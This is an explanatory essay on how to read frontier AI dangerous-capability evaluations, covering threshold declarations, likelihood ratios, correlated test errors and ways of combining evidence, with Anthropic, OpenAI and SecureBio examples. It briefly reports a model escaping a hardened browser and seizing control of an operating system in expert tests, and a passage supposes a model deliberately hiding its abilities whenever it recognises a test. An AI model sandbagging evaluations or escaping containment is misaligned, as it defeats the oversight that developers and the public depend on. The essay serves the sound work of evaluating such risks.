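The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Otherwise the model needed stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical".

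A model's distance from a threshold also affects how much testing it gets. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a developer may accept a modest improvement without further study if the model is far from any threshold, because even a large measurement error wouldn't matter. Close to a threshold, the same improvement can lead to much more extensive tests.

The thresholds are often vague. In a separate brief on biosafety, the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers' thresholds all refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, so somebody still has to decide whether a 2.53-fold improvement in written plans is significant.

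### What "cannot rule out" tells a reader

Suppose a developer rules out a capability only when it is at least 95% sure that the capability is absent, and otherwise says that it cannot rule the capability out. If it starts from even odds in the earlier example, it will rule out the capability for scores below about 45. It will say "cannot rule out" for 99% of capable models and 68% of incapable ones, so that statement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

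The table shows how its meaning depends on the developer's standard.

| Certainty the developer requires | Rules out below a score of | Chance of capability after "ruled out" | Chance of capability after "cannot rule out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53 | 7% | 72% |
| 95% | 45 | 2% | 59% |
| 99% | 37 | 0.5% | 53% |

A more cautious developer makes the declaration more often, so its declaration is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous. If a capable model has a 2% chance of causing harm, the declaration in the middle row raises the estimated risk only from 1% to about 1.2%, before counting any new safeguards. The reader mainly loses the strong reassurance that "ruled out" would have given.

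When a company declares that a model is above a threshold, the safeguards it adds may not be further evidence of risk. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put stricter protections on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary, because it wanted to be prepared and to start improving them. When it released Opus 4 with those protections, it was still evaluating whether the model needed them and said it might remove them. A reader estimating the risk from Opus 4 would have learned more from its scores than from the decision to add protections.

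OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its 7 August declaration about Astra, gave no scores, so readers couldn't tell how close the model was to the Critical level. The declaration still led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and to begin monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing.

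On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and used an ordinary account to gain full control of a hardened operating system. These details justify a much larger update than the August declaration did.

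Biology has been harder to settle. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models did too well on most of the quick tests for it to argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. The company added that this uncertainty made it harder to persuade other developers and governments to act.

"Does not cross the threshold" can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective. In July, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict but added that the model was "not close" to replacing the company's researchers. That addition is more informative than the verdict alone, though a measured distance from the threshold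 would be better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two biological and chemical thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic found the capability for CB-1 but not for CB-2, yet introduced protections for both. It argues that thresholds like CB-2 create a bias towards "not crossed", because showing that a model has crossed one takes evidence about nearly the whole path to a weapon, which nobody can safely test, while one missing or uncertain step is enough to conclude that it hasn't.

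If a model fails at a step, that is good evidence against the dangerous capability, provided the step is necessary and the test was sensitive. If it is unclear whether the model can do the step, the probability should stay roughly where it was, but a result reported only as above or below a threshold can't show that uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that a later model probably hadn't reached CB-2, but notes that the finding depended heavily on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

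### The case for fixing a line in advance

If a developer can choose the threshold after seeing the score, it can always set one just above that score. A result below the threshold is then certain whether or not the model is dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the threshold is fixed beforehand, the result at least keeps its likelihood ratio of 0.19. Gekker and colleagues therefore want thresholds that are convenient to measure, closely tied to a threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed them.

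Fixed thresholds also commit companies to act in a way that publishing a probability, such as 55%, does not. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers because it had to treat them as a requirement for releasing its models.

A threshold also suits the decision, since a developer either adds a safeguard or doesn't. In the example, a higher score always means a higher probability of the capability, so the best rule is to add the safeguard above some score. That score depends on how bad it is to leave a dangerous model unprotected compared with adding needless safeguards. For someone who starts from even odds and thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is 60. If the first mistake is ten times as bad, the best threshold is about 48. A developer can use one threshold for its own decision and still publish the score, so that readers with other priorities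 can apply theirs.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety. Moving the line from 60 to 50 would catch 98% of capable models instead of 84%, but would also put half of the incapable ones above it. A score above the line would then have a likelihood ratio of only 2, while a score below it would be stronger evidence that a model is incapable, with a ratio of 0.05. A cautious line is better for deciding when to act, but crossing it isn't proof of danger.

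Developers sometimes change their thresholds. Anthropic's public log shows that it revised CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, on 26 May 2026, two weeks before the system card that reported Mythos 5 was below it. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about, and the timing doesn't disprove that. But changing a threshold so soon before reporting a result gives outsiders less protection against motivated reasoning. Publishing the scores would let them check the result against the old threshold as well.

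### Reporting more than one number

The simplest improvement is to publish the score with its confidence interval and the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says assessments may include error margins or confidence intervals, because small differences can change a judgement about capability.

Reporting which of several bands a score falls in can also preserve much of the information that a single threshold loses. In the example, bands divided at 50, 60 and 70 have likelihood ratios of 0.05, 0.4, 2.5 and 22. When a model is capable, an evaluator who learns only the band will on average put the probability that it is capable at 76%, compared with 73% if they learn only whether the score is above or below the single threshold and 78% if they learn the exact score. The developer can still set the bands in advance and attach an action to each.

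The LessWrong post proposes something similar for biology. Developers would keep their highest thresholds but add earlier warning levels based on measurements such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how much correction the model needs. Reaching a level would trigger protections unless the developer could justify not adding them. The post leaves specialists to set the levels, which would be the hard part. If many harmless models reached the early levels, developers might treat the warnings as routine.

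Anthropic has moved towards fuller reports. Since February 2026, its policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Readers get more information, but may find it harder to tell when the company has broken a promise.

A score is also hard to interpret when it has no threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran weeks of simulated laboratory work. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for what would be concerning. The result can help track progress, but it gives readers little basis for estimating a likelihood ratio.

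Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to reducing a model's danger to a single number. In *FUSE*, they measured 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology, reporting what each model knows, how well it resists persistent attempts to get dangerous help, how often it complies, and how harmful its answers are when it does. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. The measures have different units, and Jin and colleagues argue that adding them would be meaningless.

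Adding or averaging the measures would hide the differences between them. But anyone deciding whether to release a model has to weigh the measures against each other somehow, and how much each should count depends on the threat. A model's resistance to misuse matters a great deal if the attacker is an ordinary customer, but very little if the attacker has stolen the model's weights. Separate scores let each reader decide how much each measure should count for the threat in question.

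The same study shows why a threshold needs a well-calibrated scale. An AI judge ranked the models' answers similarly to three human experts, but its harm scores averaged 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. If the threshold were 60, an answer that the judge scored at 70 would be above it, but the experts might give the same answer about 52, which is below it. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models and not to measure their absolute risk.

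## How much do many evaluations add to one?

Evaluators rarely rely on a single test. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra several sets of written questions, two agent tasks and a refusal benchmark, and its virologists also questioned the model themselves. When several results point the same way, multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence.

A negative result from the imperfect test used earlier (80% sensitivity, 5% false positives) has a likelihood ratio of 0.21, which lowers a 50% probability of the capability to 17%. A second negative result, from an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's, brings the combined ratio to 0.044 and the probability to 4%. But if the second test always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 17%.

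Multiplying is correct only if the results are independent given the hypothesis. Among models that have the capability, one test's result must not help predict another's, and the same must hold among models that lack it. Otherwise the correct rule is:

**likelihood ratio of both results = ratio of the first × ratio of the second, given the first**

The tests may still agree. Two good tests of one capability usually will, because capable models do well on both and other models do badly. The problem arises when the tests are wrong in the same ways.

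### Ten tests with one shared weakness

Suppose ten tests each miss a real capability 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that a capable model gets ten negative results is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million.

Now suppose one team ran all ten tests, and there is a 5% chance that its elicitation was inadequate for every one of them. Each test still misses 20% of the time, but 5 of those 20 percentage points come from the shared failure. The chance that a capable model gets n negative results is then:

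**0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158^n**

As the team adds tests, the second term soon becomes negligible, but the first stays at 5%. The last column of the table starts from a 50% chance that the model has the capability and assumes, for simplicity, that incapable models always get negative results.

| Negative results in a row | Chance from a capable model, independent errors | Chance from a capable model, shared failure possible | Chance of capability afterwards, shared failure possible |
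|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

After three tests, nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the chance of a shared failure. Seven more tests lower the probability only from 5.1% to 4.8%. If the team instead stopped at three and reduced that chance from 5% to 1%, the probability would fall to 1.4%.

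Positive results have a similar limit. If there is a 5% chance that the answers to all ten tests leaked into the training data, in which case even an incapable model would do well, ten positive results can't multiply the odds that the model has the capability by more than 20.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) applies the same reasoning to reports that give tiny probabilities of catastrophe. Such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose a report gives one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

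Unanimous evidence can even reduce confidence, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true*. One of their examples is testing whether numbers are prime for use in cryptography. Once they allowed for a small chance of systemic failure, they found that some analyses had underestimated the tests' false-negative rate by a factor of up to 2^80.

The same thing can happen with easy capability tests. Suppose the software again has a 5% chance of being faulty, in which case every model gets a negative result. When the software works, incapable models get a positive result on 30% of the tests. After three negative results, the probability of the capability falls from 50% to 13%. After ten, it rises back to 39%, because an incapable model would normally have got about three positive results by then, so faulty software has become the most likely explanation for the negative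 results.

### Where shared errors come from

A model with strong general reasoning may score well on virology, chemistry and hacking questions without being able to carry out an attack in any of those areas. Several high scores may therefore be evidence of the same general ability.

Different companies also use the same questions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* finds the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench in several developers' reports, though developers sometimes use different versions or report them differently. If a question set is flawed, similar results from three companies may share the same error.

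Graders can cause the same problem. The AI judge used by Jin and colleagues rated models' resistance to misuse about 24 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, and it also overrated the harmfulness of the models' answers. Averaging the results of ten tests graded by that judge would not remove its bias. Prompts written from one template cause this problem within a single test.

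### How strongly do benchmark scores move together?

Scores on general benchmarks are closely correlated across models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.82 among eight benchmarks, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found 0.79 across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations. Epoch AI reports a median of 0.73, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

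Most of these benchmarks don't test dangerous capabilities, and part of the agreement between them comes from comparing old models with new ones. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no fall. Krakauer found that the main component's share of the variation on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived, but the later figure comes from only four models.

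A high correlation between tests doesn't by itself show that they share errors. In the earlier example, scores averaged 70 for capable models and 50 for others, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. If half the models are capable, two such tests will have a correlation of 0.5 even if their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.79 would mean that the tests also have a correlation of 0.58 within each group. If every pair of tests were like this, ten tests would provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and adding more tests could never raise that above about 1.7.

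More benchmarks can still add some information. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on benchmarks that imitate paid work from their scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variation, and a model with three factors explained 81%. The advantage of using several factors appeared with linear methods but reversed with decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall. Treating all benchmarks as the same test would lose information, although *AI Cartography* (2026) calls it a "naive assumption of many leaderboards" that each one measures a separate, unrelated ability.

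The reason for the correlation matters too. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI also found another, weaker pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models did well on agent tasks but worse on vision and advanced mathematics. It takes this as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a developer could train a dangerous skill that general scores wouldn't reveal, so evaluators would need to test for it directly.

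### Necessary steps and repeated measures

How results combine also depends on what the tests cover. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, recommends matching tasks to the steps on a path to harm, so that together they help estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. If every step is necessary, one reliable negative result is enough to limit the risk from that path, but a strong case that the model can complete it requires positive results on every step.

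Suppose a route has four necessary steps, and an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the model can do each one, independently of the others. The chance that it can do all four is then 41%. Suppose also that the tests' errors are independent. The table compares running the imperfect test once on each step with running four such tests on a single ability that the model initially has a 41% chance of having.

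| Results | Chance the model can do all four necessary steps | Chance the model has the one ability |
|---|---|---|
| Four positive | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Three positive, one negative | 44% | 99.8% |
| Two positive, two negative | 20% | 89% |
| Four negative | 4.4% | 0.1% |

If all the tests measure the same ability, and three are positive and one is negative, the model probably has that ability, since the negative result is most likely a miss. But if the tests cover different steps of a route, the positive results can't make up for the negative one. If the test for the step with the negative result had a sensitivity of 99% instead of 80%, the chance of completing the route would be only 4%.

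Shared errors mainly affect the last column. If there is a 5% chance that elicitation failed for all four tests, the chance that the model has the ability after four negative results is about 4% instead of 0.1%.

Assuming the steps themselves are independent can also make a model look safer than it is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. If the four abilities always occurred together, the chance of having all of them would be 80%, compared with 41% if they were independent. With ten steps, the figures would be 80% and 11%.

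An attacker may also have a substitute for a step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* distinguishes cases where an attacker needs every technique to work, needs only one to work and can try them all, or must choose one. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a model can make one technique work and an independent 30% chance that it can make another work. The table shows the effect of a perfectly reliable negative result on the first technique.

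| What the attacker needs | Chance of success before the test | Chance after the negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Both techniques | 12% | 0% |
| Either technique, and can try both | 58% | 30% |
| Either technique, but can try only one | 40% | 30% |

A negative result on a necessary step therefore rules out the harm only if every other route to the harm needs that step too.

### Mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra

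SecureBio published its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December 2026. The model scored about 61% on both the Virology Capabilities Test and an updated version that is harder to answer using shortcuts, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on each. It did slightly better on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. Without biological safeguards, it was slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at getting past DNA suppliers' screening (69.8% compared with 72.8%). SecureBio judged the changes to be mixed rather than a distinct step up in biological capability.

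That conclusion is sensible because, if the two models were equally able, we would expect some scores to rise and others to fall by chance. The two virology results shouldn't count as separate improvements, because one test is an update of the other. The updated test is still useful as a check for shortcuts, because GPT-6.2 Astra's score should have dropped if the model had relied heavily on them.

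The lower scores are not very reassuring either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the median expert on all the knowledge tests, so a slightly lower molecular biology score is unlikely to mean that it lacks a necessary skill. Someone who already knew how GPT-6 Astra performed should change their estimate of biological capability very little.

Small differences can also come from the scoring, since SecureBio leaves out questions a model refuses. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April, two other models scored higher on the pathogen and molecular biology questions. But those two models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, so the scores were based on different sets of questions.

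SecureBio considered its most important finding to be that, with the classifiers off, the early version failed to refuse requests for help evading screening. Asking more knowledge questions, however many, would not have revealed this problem.

### Methods for combining evidence

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, with probabilities attached to each link. In the ten-test example, "elicitation was adequate" would be one box with arrows to all ten results, so new evidence about it changes how to interpret every result. Suppose the team tries its setup on a positive control that an adequate setup would certainly detect and an inadequate one would detect only 10% of the time. If the setup detects the control, the chance of a shared failure falls from 5% to 0.5%, and so does the chance that the model is capable after ten negative results.

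*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to combine test results with expert judgement when setting thresholds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses them to represent causes that several attack paths share.

However, the networks need many probabilities. A box with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024, few of which anyone has measured. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, and that this is "rarely justified".

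The nine cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* partly avoid this. Their experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, given success at the previous step and the AI model's benchmark score. But the risk models rely on only two hacking benchmarks, even for steps such as deceiving employees, so a flaw in either benchmark could distort many estimates at once. The researchers also tried replacing the human experts with five simulated ones, all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' estimates varied less than the humans', but agreement between five copies of one model is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

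Hierarchical models use data from many AI models to estimate how much different tests have in common. They might put general ability at the top, narrower skills below it and individual tests at the bottom. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that factor models, which work similarly, allow each benchmark its own errors. Principal component analysis, a simpler method, mixes those errors into its estimate of ability. Neither method can reliably separate a shared ability from a shared error, because ability and error can both make scores rise and fall together. For example, if the same harness lowered every model's score on every test, the scores alone wouldn't show it.

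A safety case supports a main claim with smaller claims, each with its own evidence. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main claim is that an AI assistant doesn't raise a certain risk above a set limit. The supporting claims include that the test requests resemble those of real attackers, that the model behaves in testing as it does in use, and that it adds no risk by any other route. Laying out the claims this way makes it easier to see when several pieces of evidence depend on one assumption. But an argument that needs many claims to be true can be weak even if each one is plausible. If ten claims are all necessary and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

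Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing or averaging them, as weather forecasters do. Even if the models give different estimates of the risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them. That result is weaker evidence if the models rely on the same experts and benchmarks. Nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe against outcomes, as forecasters check theirs against the next day's weather, because no such catastrophe has happened.

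### Why different kinds of evidence add more

Suppose evaluators run three tests of one kind and three of another, and each kind has an independent 5% chance of a shared failure. A capable model then has about a 0.3% chance of getting six negative results. With six tests of the same kind, the chance is 5%. Six negative results from the mixed set are much stronger evidence because two unrelated failures would have to happen together.

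This advantage shrinks if the same thing could make both kinds of test miss a dangerous ability. A model that deliberately hides its abilities might hide them in every test, and a 1% chance of this would keep the figure above 1%. More tests that the model can recognise as tests wouldn't help much, but evidence from real use might.

Jin and colleagues tested 12 models and found correlations of only 0.33 to 0.56 among three measures: chemical and biological knowledge, resistance to misuse, and the harmfulness of the answers models gave when they complied. The small sample makes these figures imprecise, but they suggest that measuring resistance adds information that another knowledge test would not.

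Different kinds of evidence can also be used to answer different questions. The laboratory trial showed that AI gave novices little visible help with practical work, which ten more written exams would not have revealed.

Exams on different subjects, such as virology and chemistry, can give wrong results for the same reason if one team runs both with the same software and grader. Evaluators may learn more about a model's virology skills from a second virology exam, run by another team with its own questions, tools and graders, than from the chemistry exam.
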